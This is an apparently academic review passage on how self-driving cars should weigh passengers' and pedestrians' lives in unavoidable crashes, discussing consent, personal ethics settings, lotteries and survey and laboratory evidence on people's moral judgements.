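Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, illustrates this point with the example of a pizza delivery. You can presume that the delivery driver agrees to bring your pizza, but not that he agrees to be run over to stop your car from hitting the back of a truck. Bracanović concludes that selfish settings treat other people merely as means. That is true of the delivery driver, whose body would be used to stop the car. It is less convincing for pedestrians in the path of a car that stays on course, because the passenger would be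 just as safe if they weren't there, though these pedestrians haven't consented to being hit either.

The setting may not reflect the consent of everyone in the car either. Suppose the passenger has chosen a weight of 0.4 and her young son is sitting beside her, with the same 0.8 chance of dying if the car swerves. An impartial car would now stay on course, because swerving causes 1.6 expected deaths and staying causes 1.5. At 0.4 the car swerves, so the mother's generosity exposes her son to a risk he may not have agreed to.

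### The prisoner's dilemma

Gogoll and Müller argue that everyone has a selfish reason to want a mandatory setting. Pan's (2022) slides on their argument, *Autonomous cars*, give their example of three people in two cars. Each person is equally likely to be in either car. Suppose two of them are in one car, the third is alone in the other, and only one car's occupants can survive.

If every car must minimise harm, the lone traveller dies. If every car instead protects its own occupants, and each is equally likely to succeed, an average of 1.5 people die. Each person's chance of dying is therefore one-third under the mandatory rule and one-half under selfish settings.

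People might still not choose the safer arrangement for themselves. Suppose chance decides which car's software determines who survives. If it is the car with two people in it, those two survive under either setting. If it is the lone traveller's car, she dies under a harm-minimising setting and the other two die under a selfish one. The table shows the resulting risks for one of the three people, assuming the other two share a setting.

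| Her setting | Her chance of dying if the others minimise harm | Her chance of dying if the others are selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise harm | 1 in 3 (33%) | 2 in 3 (67%) |
| Selfish | 1 in 6 (17%) | 1 in 2 (50%) |

She lowers her own risk by choosing the selfish setting, whatever the others do. But if all three choose it, each faces a 50% risk instead of 33%. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should impose a single rule, which Bracanović quotes as "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

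### Who gains from a single rule?

The argument depends on people regularly changing places. Someone who is the lone traveller with probability *p* has a chance *p* of dying under a mandatory harm-minimising rule, and a 50% chance if all cars are selfish. A commuter who drives alone four days out of five does better with selfish cars, while a couple who always travel together do much better under the mandatory rule. The dilemma therefore gives the commuter no selfish reason to accept the rule, though she may have good moral reasons to do so.

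Pedestrians do not fit the model because they have no setting to choose. If two drivers both choose selfish settings, each suffers from the other's choice, but a driver who sets her car to favour her over pedestrians suffers nothing in return unless she also walks. Someone who drives everywhere therefore gains while someone who walks everywhere loses, and the state would have to justify protecting the walker on grounds of fairness.

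Gogoll and Müller also expect most people to choose selfishly when they can. Bracanović cites a poll in which 64% of participants said they would sacrifice even a child to save themselves. But in Krügel and Uhl's experiment, participants who imagined being in the self-driving car accepted a little extra risk to protect a larger group. People may therefore be less selfish about small risks than about certain death.

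### The autonomy reply

Jason Millar (2015) argued that a technology can act as a moral proxy by carrying out a moral choice on its user's behalf. He said, as quoted by Contissa and colleagues, that designers should build in options "allowing the choice to be left to the user". Bracanović likewise objects that a mandatory setting replaces a person's own moral judgement with the state's when lives are at stake. He doesn't think a referendum would solve this, because the majority can be wrong.

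This reply is persuasive when a passenger wants to take on more risk herself, but much less so when she wants to put more risk on others, who have their own lives to make decisions about. Unlike most refusals of treatment, an egoistic setting saves the passenger only by letting somebody else die.

Bracanović also rejects personal settings. He thinks cars should have no ethics settings at all, meaning no rules that choose one human life over another. He accepts that a mandatory setting would save more lives, but compares it to Harris's survival lottery. In both, someone dies because she happened to be outnumbered, and people might live in fear of this even if the scheme improved their chances of survival. He presents this as a conceptual comparison, not as evidence of how people would feel.

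A car without such rules still has to do something in an emergency. If it brakes and stays in its lane, it hits whoever is in front of it, and its designer knows this beforehand.

Value judgements also affect how a car's software classifies objects, before it chooses where to steer. Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) explain in *What Should AI See?* that the camera software estimates how likely an object is to belong to each of several categories. Suppose it puts a 60% probability on empty street and 40% on a dog. If missing a dog is twice as bad as detecting one that isn't there, treating the object as street has an expected harm of 0.8 (0.4 × 2) and treating it as a dog has an expected harm of 0.6 (0.6 × 1), so the software should classify it as a dog. Most software picks the likelier category, which treats both mistakes as equally bad.

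Chan and colleagues surveyed the public on how bad such mistakes are. People who took a passenger's perspective gave significantly different answers from people who imagined being outside the car. The differences were large enough to affect how reliably the software detected pedestrians at a critical distance. A manufacturer could therefore favour passengers over pedestrians without offering a crash setting.

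Competition may push manufacturers to favour passengers. Bracanović quotes an example in which two companies' cars each eliminate 80% of deaths, leaving 20 out of every 100. Those 20 are ten passengers and ten pedestrians with the first company's cars, but two passengers and 18 pedestrians with the second's, so buyers would flock to the second company.

### Would people buy a car that might sacrifice them?

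Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, looked for this conflict in six online surveys of 1,928 Americans in total. In the first, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But in the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

In the third survey, participants rated how likely they were to buy such a car, on a scale up to 100, if it might sacrifice them and a family member. The median was 19, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. In the fourth, participants divided 100 points among several crash rules. They gave the rule of killing the passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in a car they would buy.

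Most participants did not want the law to require this sacrifice either. In the fifth survey, average support for legally enforcing it was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that a harm-minimising law might delay the adoption of safer cars and so cause more deaths than it prevented. They also warned that these were early attitudes to a new issue and might change.

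Later surveys have only partly confirmed the pattern. In a 2021 survey by Liu and Liu, 580 people in China showed no clear moral preference between saving the most people and saving the car's occupants, but were willing to pay more for a car that saved the occupants (cited in Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues, 2022, *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*).

Takaguchi and colleagues surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan. When choosing a rule for a car they were buying, British participants most often chose to save the most lives (46%), and Japanese participants most often chose to save pedestrians (57%). Saving the occupants was chosen by 23% of the British participants and 16% of the Japanese. In both countries, the most popular rule to buy was also the most popular rule for all cars, so the gap between the two choices was much smaller than the one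 Bonnefon and colleagues had found.

The gap widened when participants thought about their families. If a young relative would often be in the car, 57% in Britain and 40% in Japan wanted the car to save its occupants. If the relative would often be a pedestrian, 50% in Britain and 74% in Japan wanted it to save pedestrians. This supports Gogoll and Müller's worry that people would set the knob to favour themselves, or at least those they love.

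Mandatory crash settings reduced interest in buying self-driving cars. Before hearing about crash rules, 74% of British participants said they were likely to buy one, but this fell to 47% if every car had to save its occupants. In Japan, the share fell from 82% to 60% if every car had to save pedestrians. Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that personal settings would lead the most people to switch to self-driving cars, and so save the most lives, at least initially.

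But they never asked how likely people were to buy a car with a choice of settings. Their evidence is that about 77% of British participants and 79% of Japanese participants said they would buy a car under at least one of the three rules. Participants were answering about roads where every car followed the same rule. Someone willing to buy an egoistic car might be less willing to share the road with other people's egoistic cars.

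If mandatory rules do put buyers off, many more people could die. Suppose 1,000 people a year would die if all cars were ordinary, and 100 if all were self-driving. If 74% of cars are self-driving, 334 people die. If a mandatory rule reduces that share to 50%, 550 people die, only 50 of them because of self-driving cars. Even a perfect crash rule that saved all 50 would leave 500 deaths, still more than 334. Pedestrians would then have a reason to tolerate egoistic settings, because they too would be safer with more self-driving cars.

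This depends on people doing what they say in surveys, and a temporary drop in sales would matter less than a permanent one. Governments could also offer subsidies, as Takaguchi and colleagues suggest, or allow personal settings at first and impose a single rule once self-driving cars have largely replaced ordinary ones. Robotaxi passengers don't buy the car, and the company that owns it might choose the setting for them.

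### Regulated defaults with limited choice

In *Autonomous vehicles and ethical settings*, Formosa (2022) defends a compromise in which regulators mandate the default settings and users have limited control over them. He draws on research into choice architecture, or how the presentation of options affects what people choose. Many people keep a product's default setting, so a harm-minimising default could achieve much of what a mandatory rule would, without taking the decision away from those who care about it.

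The limits on the passenger's choice matter as much as the default. Suppose regulators set the default weight on the passenger at 0.5 and let her choose anything from 0.4 to 0.6. In the example with three pedestrians, the car swerves at every permitted setting. If the upper limit is 0.7, she can make the car stay on course, which raises the expected number of deaths from 0.8 to 1.5.

An upper limit of 0.5 on the weight passengers give their own lives could answer the consent objection. A passenger could accept more risk to protect others but could never value her own life above theirs. If she was alone, she would need only her own consent; otherwise, everyone in the car would have to agree. If a child was on board, the car could return to 0.5. The limit would also fit the EU's rule that fully automated vehicles may not treat people outside the car as less important than those inside. It would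 still override a passenger who refuses any risk of being sacrificed, though she could choose not to get in if she had another way to travel.

The EU's expert group also called for user choice and informed consent, but in the agreements people accept when they use a vehicle's services, not in crashes. The recommendation appears in the chapter on data and algorithms in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). The group wants companies to go beyond "take-it-or-leave-it" consent and let people revise their choices over time. It also wants industry standards that protect people without relying on consent alone.

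The group does not mention a passenger's choice in its recommendation on crash dilemmas. It says a car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash may be ethical if it results from the way the car continuously distributes risk, with the aims of improving safety and treating different kinds of road user equally. This is hard to reconcile with a knob, since each passenger who turned it would change the distribution for everybody nearby. But the advice about consent could apply to an altruistic setting. A passenger who chose one years ago should have a chance to change her mind, just as a patient should before staff act on her waiver.

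### Leaving the choice to chance

Some people dislike both cars that put their passengers first and cars that save the most lives, and would rather the car chose at random. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) explains this appeal by separating impartiality from the rules that can put it into practice. Impartiality means only that personal characteristics such as age or sex do not affect the decision. If a car must hit either a man or a woman, it could be impartial by choosing at random, by alternating from one crash to the next, or by always staying on course. Saving the most lives is also impartial, but it does not settle a choice between one person and another.

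Random choice can also kill more people than necessary. Suppose a car will kill a mother and her child if it goes straight, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. A random draw among all three options has a one in three chance of killing both. It makes more sense to rule out going straight and draw lots between the other two, which combines a rule that minimizes deaths with a lottery.

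Paulo and colleagues tested three impartial rules on 102 people, using dilemmas between two individuals. Participants could save one, save the other or follow the impartial rule. They chose the impartial option 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant a random choice and 61% when it meant alternating. They were most willing to be impartial between a man and a woman (90%) and least willing between a child and an elderly person (41%). The study did not test whether people would prefer a random choice to saving a larger group.

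*Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021) did let people leave the decision to chance. Participants in a German laboratory earned money by doing a tedious task. Some of them then had to choose whether to wipe out one person's earnings, wipe out two people's, or let a computer pick between these two options at random. When the decision was hypothetical, 35% chose the random draw and 56% chose to wipe out one person's earnings. When the money was real, 46% chose the random draw and 48% chose to wipe out one person's earnings. Each group had only about 50 decision-makers, so the difference between 35% and 46% may be due to chance.

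To find out whether people were just avoiding the decision, Bodenschatz and colleagues asked 72 others to rate how moral each option was. Half gave their highest rating to someone who chose the random draw, and 46% gave theirs to someone who took from one person. Many people therefore seem to think a lottery is the right choice, not just a way to avoid deciding.

Among 389 Americans who considered a car that had to kill either one pedestrian or two, 68% wanted it to kill the one and 31% wanted it to choose at random. In a hospital case, 51% of another 372 Americans chose a random draw between two patients, a 50-year-old with a 75% chance of survival and a 59-year-old with an 85% chance. Because this case set one patient against another, it doesn't show that most people would hold a lottery for a ventilator if two people could survive instead of one. None of these participants imagined being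 at risk themselves, and Bodenschatz and colleagues suggest that people in danger might find a lottery easier to accept than a direct sacrifice.

A coin toss is fair, but it leads to more expected deaths than necessary when the groups differ in size. In Gogoll and Müller's example, it causes 1.5 expected deaths, the same number as selfish settings. In the case of the passenger facing three pedestrians, it gives the passenger a 40% chance of dying and each pedestrian a 25% chance. That makes 1.15 expected deaths, compared with 0.8 if the car always swerves.

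A lottery also doesn't protect someone who refuses. If the passenger has said she does not want to die for strangers, the car still swerves half the time. The other half, it stays on course and hits the pedestrians, who would also refuse. A fair draw gives each side the same chance of avoiding harm, but whoever loses is harmed without having agreed to it. Harris's survival lottery also picks its victims at random, but this does not give anyone permission to take their organs.

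Lotteries are easier to defend when they hand out something that nobody has a prior claim to. Bodenschatz and colleagues mention hospitals in Pennsylvania that used a lottery to allocate remdesivir, a Covid-19 drug. According to anecdotal reports, patients who didn't get the drug still supported the system. Those patients lost a chance of treatment, whereas a bystander who loses a car's lottery is hit by a vehicle that would otherwise have missed her.

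If everyone on the road had actually agreed to a lottery beforehand, its result would not be imposed on anyone without their consent. But like the six people before the disaster, they would have more reason to choose a rule that the car must always swerve. If each had an equal chance of being any of the four people, their risk of death would be 20% under that rule and 29% with a coin flip.

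## What have experiments found about consent and numbers?

Researchers have often asked participants whether one person should die so that several others can live, but they have very rarely told participants what that person wants. In *Consent and the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Ocampo and Phillips (2022) came closest to testing consent against the number of lives saved, because some of the victims in their dilemmas volunteer.

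### Victims who volunteer

In one of Ocampo and Phillips's dilemmas, you and a tour guide are in a rowboat on a freezing lake in Alaska when three fishermen capsize nearby. You pull two of them in, but one is nearly twice as heavy as the others, and the boat will sink if he stays. The only way to save the other two is to throw him back. In a second version, he offers to jump, but his legs have gone numb and he needs your help. In a third, you have to row away from a fisherman who is still in the water. Ocampo and Phillips treat the first two versions as harm as a means and the third as harm as a side effect.

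In the first study, 148 Americans recruited online read 11 such dilemmas, each in one of the three versions, and rated how appropriate the action was from 0 to 100. Participants rated killing a volunteer as much more appropriate than killing someone who had said nothing, and even as more appropriate than causing a death as a side effect without consent.

The second study had 201 participants and seven dilemmas, and some of the victims harmed as a side effect now also volunteered. The fisherman in the water, for example, shouts at you to go and leave him. Consent again made the harm more acceptable, and it also shrank the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect (p = .036 for the interaction). That difference was statistically significant when the victim said nothing (p = .008) but not when he volunteered (p = .084). With only seven dilemmas, the size of this reduction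 is uncertain. The evidence that volunteering makes harm more acceptable is stronger, because the effect appeared in both studies.

The result fits a veto rule that forbids using people as a means unless they agree. But the heavy fisherman would drown anyway if he stayed on board and the boat sank, while the young man in Transplant would go home healthy if the surgeon left him alone. Participants may find it easier to accept a sacrifice from someone who would die anyway.

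The rowboat dilemma is also an odd example of harm as a means. The other two would be safe if the heavy fisherman vanished, so by Thomson's test his death is a side effect. Ocampo and Phillips classify it as a means because you act on him directly. In this dilemma, at least, his offer may be making it more acceptable to throw a person overboard, but not to use a person as a means.

The victims either volunteer or say nothing, and none refuses. The researchers also did not vary the size of the larger group to see whether saving more lives could make up for missing consent. Participants find the harm more acceptable when the victim volunteers than when he says nothing, but this doesn't show that they would find it less acceptable if he refused. If they already assume that a silent man does not want to die, hearing him say so might change their judgment very little.

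Ocampo and Phillips asked participants how far each victim had consented. Participants who perceived more consent also found the action more appropriate, even after controlling for which version of the scenario they had read. This correlation doesn't show that perceived consent made the action seem more appropriate, because people who have decided to throw a man overboard may prefer to believe that he would agree.

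### Sacrificing oneself

Experiments can also study consent by putting the participant in the victim's place. Huebner and Hauser (2011) gave people Thomson's three options of doing nothing, turning the trolley onto a stranger or turning it onto themselves. Sachdeva, Iliev and colleagues (2015) report in *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas* that 48% of these participants chose the stranger, the option Thomson thought wrong, and 33% chose themselves.

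Sachdeva and colleagues then compared self-sacrifice with sacrificing someone else in the footbridge case. Earlier researchers had usually ruled out jumping by describing the participant as too light to stop the trolley. The team asked 122 students in India and the United States to rate their approval of each action from 1 to 6. In dilemmas like the footbridge, the students approved more of sacrificing themselves (3.78) than of sacrificing another person (3.31). In dilemmas like the switch, the two ratings did not differ significantly (3.87 for themselves and 3.98 for another person).

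In a second study, 422 students, mostly in Iran, approved of sacrificing themselves most, a stranger less and a close relative least. Consent could explain why self-sacrifice came first, since neither the stranger nor the relative had agreed to die. Admiration for people who give up a lot does not fully explain the ranking, because sacrificing a relative would also mean a terrible loss.

The third study counts against that explanation. Its drawings showed the footbridge either from the participant's own viewpoint or with somebody else on it. From their own viewpoint, participants approved more of jumping (4.44) than of pushing (3.47), but this preference disappeared when the drawing showed somebody else. A stranger who jumps has consented as fully as a participant who jumps, so consent alone should have produced the same preference in both cases. Sachdeva and colleagues mention that showing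 somebody else may have made the scene less vivid.

In *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) had 189 participants in Osnabrück drive along a mountain road in virtual reality. Participants had four seconds to choose between hitting a group of people and steering towards a chasm. When the group had two people, 52% chose the chasm. This rose to 57% for three people, 63% for four and about 70% for five, six or seven.

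Most participants made the same choice regardless of the group's size, with 39% always sacrificing themselves and 20% never doing so. A further 17% switched to self-sacrifice once the group reached a certain size, and the rest followed no consistent pattern. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) describes the same experiment and adds that some participants thought the car, travelling at 36 km/h, was too slow to kill anyone. These participants may have hit the group because they expected injuries, not deaths.

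Surveys give mixed results on whether people would sacrifice themselves for others. In a study by Frank and colleagues, people who imagined being the passenger were more willing to sacrifice a pedestrian than people who imagined being the pedestrian. Most of the imagined passengers still preferred to sacrifice themselves, according to *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (2021). But *All things equal* (Milford, Malgir and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in Sui's 2023 survey of 460 people were reluctant to give up their own lives for five others.

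These experiments don't show that people would consent to a car that sacrifices them. A person who consents lets someone else, or a manufacturer, do something to her, which is different from deciding to steer into a chasm herself. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that a person might choose to sacrifice himself and still object to someone else sacrificing him.

One person's willingness also can't substitute for another's. Among the participants, 57% chose the chasm to save three people. If a designer relied on that result and made every car at the bend hit the wall instead of three pedestrians, the cars would act against the wishes of 43 out of 100 passengers with the same mix of preferences.

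### Numbers without anyone's wishes

Most participants save the larger group when they are in no danger themselves and know nothing about what the victims want. In a survey on rationing in intensive care, *The Intensive Care Lifeboat* (2016), members of the public chose whether to send a lifeboat to five people or to one. The overwhelming majority sent it to the five, rejecting Taurek's proposal to toss a coin.

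People choose the same way when they have to cause a death themselves. In another part of the Osnabrück simulation, participants faced one person in one lane and two, four or six people in the other. They hit the single person in 95.4% of trials. Their starting lane made no difference, so they seem not to have minded steering towards someone who would otherwise have been safe. The size of the group didn't matter much either. Of the 189 participants, seven hit the group when it had two people, 12 when it had four and seven when it had six.

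The simulation also included a rough test of implied consent. Faulhaber and colleagues expected participants to protect people on the pavement, because someone who steps into the street implicitly accepts a small risk of injury. But 85% of participants drove onto the pavement and hit one person there to save two people in the road, and about 92% did so to save larger groups. These choices conflict with Hübner and White's protection for people outside the traffic, and with the German ethics commission's rule against sacrificing them.

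However, the scenes gave participants little reason to think about consent. Nothing indicated why the people were in the road or whether they had been careless. Bergmann and colleagues also warn that so many choices between larger and smaller groups may have led participants to think they were supposed to do arithmetic.

The largest body of evidence comes from the Moral Machine, the internet survey that Schuster discusses. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) describes its design. A typical session presents 13 scenarios in which a self-driving car must either stay on course or swerve. Those at risk may be passengers or pedestrians, drawn from 20 characters who differ in age, sex, fitness, social status and species. By October 2017, more than three million people had given over 30 million answers.

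Awad and colleagues published the main results of the Moral Machine experiment in 2018. Participants' three strongest preferences were for saving more lives, saving humans over animals, and saving the young over the old. But participants had no information about the characters' wishes. The closest thing to consent was a traffic signal showing whether a pedestrian was crossing legally, and crossing on red is not consent to being hit.

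Milford and colleagues interviewed 46 experts, most of whom had worked directly on developing automated vehicles. They described two crashes and then changed the details to see what would alter each expert's opinion. In one crash, a boulder falls in front of a car. The occupant will die if the car hits it, and a pedestrian will die if the car steers onto the pavement instead.

Seventeen experts appealed to numbers, though not all of them were committed to saving the larger group. One said that it might be justifiable for a bus to kill one person to save everyone on board, but that the standard for justifying this should be high. Another compared sacrificing one person to save more people to killing a healthy patient for organs.

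In the boulder case, eight experts refused to let the car hit the pedestrian, no matter how many people were inside. They argued that the occupants had chosen to take the risk of travelling and the pedestrian had not. This comes closer to an argument from consent than anything in the Moral Machine, but accepting the risk of travel differs from agreeing to a particular crash rule. One expert applied this argument even to children, because their parents had chosen the vehicle for them. Since the interviewers asked each expert different follow-up questions, the study cannot show whether experts generally give accepted risk more weight than numbers.

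### Choosing from behind the veil

Veil-of-ignorance experiments test whether people would agree to a rule before knowing which person in the situation they would be. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven such experiments with 6,261 participants. Some participants first considered what they would selfishly want if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the dilemma. In the footbridge case, where pushing one man to his death would save five others, they would have a 5 in 6 chance of living if someone pushed him and a 1 in 6 chance if nobody did. They then judged the ordinary version, and were more likely to approve of pushing him than people who had not done the exercise.

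The exercise had a similar effect in a medical case that resembles reallocation. In the case, as The Ladders describes it, a hospital is short of oxygen and could save nine earthquake victims by taking one patient off it. In a vehicle case with 735 participants, a car could save nine pedestrians by killing its passenger. One group imagined a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger, while a control group imagined a 9 in 10 chance. The first group was more favourable to saving the nine, although both groups had to think about probabilities and other people's positions.

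Martin, Kusev and colleagues object that this exercise invites selfishness, because in nine cases out of ten the participant is a pedestrian who benefits. In response, Bruno, Spoto and colleagues ran an experiment, reported in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (2023), that gave participants an even chance of being the passenger or one of the pedestrians, so neither rule improved their own odds. These participants were still more likely to favour saving the larger group than people who took only the passenger's perspective, so self-interest cannot fully explain the preference.

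The objection is less damaging to the argument for a numbers rule, because Harsanyi's chooser is meant to be self-interested and to have an equal chance of being each person. If the chooser instead had a half chance of being the lone passenger, that passenger would count for as much as all the pedestrians together.

Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, used a scenario about a hospital's last ventilator. Staff are already preparing a 65-year-old man for it when a 25-year-old arrives. Whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. One person survives either way, so the choice affects how many years of life are saved, not how many lives.

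In the larger of two studies, with 1,256 participants, 53% of those who had not done the exercise thought the doctor could give the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 61% of those who had. The difference was greatest among people aged 60 and over, at 33% compared with 62%, though only 37 people in that age group had done the exercise.

Behind the veil, 77% of participants wanted the younger patient to have the ventilator, but only 61% of the same people then judged it morally acceptable. So at least 16% wanted a choice for themselves that they would not call acceptable when the doctor knew who would die. This is a small piece of evidence against treating hypothetical consent as permission. Nobody asked the older patient whether he would give up his place, and no participant had to live with the result of their choice.

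### The missing refusal

Research on sacrificial dilemmas mostly uses "faceless, genderless strangers" as victims, according to *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?*. The victims are also usually silent.

| Study | People in the larger group | What participants learned about the victim's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Ocampo and Phillips | Fixed in each dilemma | He volunteers, or nothing |
| Sachdeva and colleagues | Fixed in each dilemma | Nothing, unless they were the victim |
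| Bergmann and colleagues | Two to seven | Nothing, unless they were the victim |
| Moral Machine | Varies | Nothing |
| Milford and colleagues | Changed during interviews | Nothing, though some inferred that occupants accepted the risk |
| Huang and colleagues, footbridge and vehicle | Five or nine | Nothing |
| Huang and colleagues, ventilator | One | Nothing |

A limited search, which included work from 2025 and 2026, found no experiment that tested how people weigh an explicit refusal against the number of lives saved. Researchers could fill this gap with fairly small changes to existing studies of the ventilator, car and footbridge cases. They could independently vary whether the one person volunteers, says nothing or refuses, and whether her death would save two, five, 20 or 100 others. Unlike the heavy fisherman, she should be certain to survive if nobody sacrifices her.

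People may protect someone simply because she has spoken, so the silent version would need a control in which she says something irrelevant, such as asking what time it is. The larger group should also speak in some versions, since they do not want to die either. Her reasons could matter too, because participants might respect a refusal from a mother of young children but resent one from somebody who just says that strangers are not her problem.

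The results could be analysed with the kind of model that Kim and colleagues fitted to the Moral Machine. Their model gives each feature of a scenario a weight, adds up the weights for each outcome and converts the difference into a probability of choosing it. For the new experiment, let *n* be the net number of lives saved, and let *r* be 1 if the person refuses and 0 if she says nothing. The probability that a participant approves of the sacrifice is then

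1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* + *bn* − *cr*)),

where *a* is a starting level of approval, *b* is the weight of each extra life and *c* is the weight of a refusal. Dividing *c* by *b* gives the number of extra lives that offset one refusal, which is the *w* of the penalty rule.

Suppose *a* is −1, *b* is 0.25 and *c* is 1. With a net gain of four lives, 50% of participants approve if the person is silent and 27% if she refuses. After a refusal, approval returns to 50% when the gain reaches eight lives, four more than before, so *w* is 4. If participants followed the numbers rule, *c* would be zero. If they followed a veto rule, approval would stay close to zero after a refusal however large the gain, and this formula would fit badly. The value of *w* does not establish whether a designer should use it.

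Each participant would have to judge several group sizes, because averages can hide disagreement. If half the participants never overrode a refusal and the other half always did, approval would be 50% at every group size, even though nobody was undecided. Many participants in the Osnabrück simulation either always or never sacrificed themselves, which shows that such divisions are realistic.

The researchers should also ask participants whether the person was wronged, separately from whether the action was acceptable. On Thomson's account, a rescuer can infringe someone's claim without acting wrongly overall. Participants might approve of moving a ventilator from a patient who refuses consent but think the hospital owes her family an apology or compensation. An acceptability rating alone would miss this effect of her refusal.

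In a further version, participants could choose a rule for allocating the ventilator from behind the veil of ignorance, then learn that they are the patient who will lose the ventilator. They would say whether the hospital should still follow the rule if they now refuse, and other participants would answer the same question about a stranger. If people held strangers to the rule but wanted to be exempt themselves, their choice behind the veil would be poor evidence that they had agreed to be bound by it.

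## Can people's moral judgements tell designers which rule to build?

Suppose somebody ran the missing experiment and found that most people judged four extra lives enough to offset one refusal. A designer could set *w* at 4 and tell patients that the public had chosen it. Whether the survey result is a good reason to do so depends on her purpose. A survey can help her predict whether people will accept a rule, notice morally important features of a case, or argue that the rule is right.

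A prediction that people will accept a system has to hold once the system is in use, including soon after the first death. Someone who approves of a ventilator rule on a questionnaire may feel differently when staff apply it to her father. The hospital would therefore need evidence that answers from people who resemble its patients match their behaviour and stay fairly stable. The answers would not need to be morally correct, since people can accept a bad rule or reject a good one.

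Using people's judgements to find relevant features is less demanding. If approval drops when a patient refuses, a designer whose software has no field for refusals should reconsider. But she has to check that the refusal caused the drop and that it should count. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, point out that a person's passing mood can change their answer to a trolley dilemma, and nobody would build mood into triage software. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* defends using trolley-style scenarios to find relevant features but rejects them as a blueprint for programming cars.

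A survey finding that most people would take the ventilator doesn't by itself justify a rule that lets a hospital take it. The designer needs a further premise, such as that widely shared judgements tend to be reliable, or that a public hospital should do what its public wants. She then has to defend that premise without relying on the survey.

### Passengers, pedestrians and people in a hurry

In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) showed Americans a picture of a self-driving car that had to kill either its one passenger or one pedestrian. Some participants had five seconds to choose and others had thirty. Of those with five seconds, 21.5% chose to kill the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those with thirty. The researchers had dropped about a quarter of the sample for answering too slowly or too quickly,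 so the two groups may have differed in more than their time limit.

In their last study, 128 people in a Danish laboratory each made 84 choices, as an observer, a passenger and a pedestrian in turn. The numbers of people at risk varied. The table gives the share of choices that sacrificed the pedestrians.

| Imagined position | Five-second limit | One-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 32% | 43% |
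| Observer | 39% | 50% |
| Passenger | 55% | 58% |

A designer who surveyed hurried respondents imagining themselves as pedestrians would conclude that cars should usually spare people on foot, while one who surveyed imagined passengers would conclude the opposite. Surveying observers may not solve the problem, because in the six online studies their answers differed significantly from those of imagined pedestrians but not from those of imagined passengers. Frank and colleagues suggest that this is because most participants often travelled by car, so a survey that assigns nobody a position may still favour the people inside the car.

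Some details that should not matter also changed the answers. Moving the passenger from the front seat to the back more than doubled the odds that participants would kill the pedestrian instead, although the picture showed no steering wheel. In another online study, participants were less willing to kill a pedestrian who was crossing on red. The researchers think many participants thought the red light was for the car. With clearer pictures in the laboratory, the odds of sacrificing pedestrians were 3.6 times higher if they were crossing on red. A rule based on the earlier result would have given jaywalkers extra protection, probably because of an unclear picture.

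The number of people at risk has a steadier effect. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences*, participants in both positions became more willing to sacrifice the passenger as the number of pedestrians rose from one to ten. Those who imagined being the passenger were always the least willing, but most of them also favoured sacrificing the passenger when many lives were at stake. A further experiment used indirect questions to check whether people were only trying to look unselfish, and found no sign of this.

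People are also more willing to approve of a sacrifice that would save them. Nonami, Ohtomo and colleagues (2026), in *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas*, asked 1,135 Japanese adults whether it was right to kill one person to save five. When the participants were not involved, 50.7% approved of diverting a trolley and 21.0% approved of pushing a man off a footbridge. In two other stories, where the participants were among the five, 63.1% approved of redirecting toxic fumes towards one person and 32.6% approved of stabbing a hiker. The stories differed in other ways, so the participants' position may not explain the whole gap. Nobody in the study imagined being the person killed, which is the position of anyone who dies because a hospital or a car overrides their refusal.

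### Real shocks and real dollars

Hypothetical answers would be a better guide to acceptance if people acted on them. Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues tested whether they do in *Beyond Hypotheticals* (2024), which gave 438 participants a real choice about painful but safe electric shocks. Two people would receive a shock unless the participant redirected it to a third. According to Bostyn's *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, participants had answered hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier. Those answers predicted their real choices, but he calls the connection "only very modest".

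After participants had watched the first shocks, the researchers offered them the same choice again, and 35% switched. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a later version with 794 participants across two studies, reports that about a third switched, mainly to spread the pain more evenly. Some participants considered more than the number of victims. One thought the pair would suffer less because they had each other, and another did not want to be responsible for choosing the victim.

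Surveys about one emergency at a time cannot detect this concern for fairness over time, although triage software makes recommendations week after week. People who approve of taking a ventilator from a patient might object if she had already lost her place once. We can learn less about refusal from the shock experiment, because participants knew that the people they were choosing among had volunteered.

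In an earlier experiment with mice, Bostyn's team found that people's hypothetical answers did not predict who would press a button to divert a shock, according to the British Psychological Society's *Psychology’s favourite moral thought experiment doesn’t predict real-world behaviour*. The answers did predict how quickly those who pressed the button did so.

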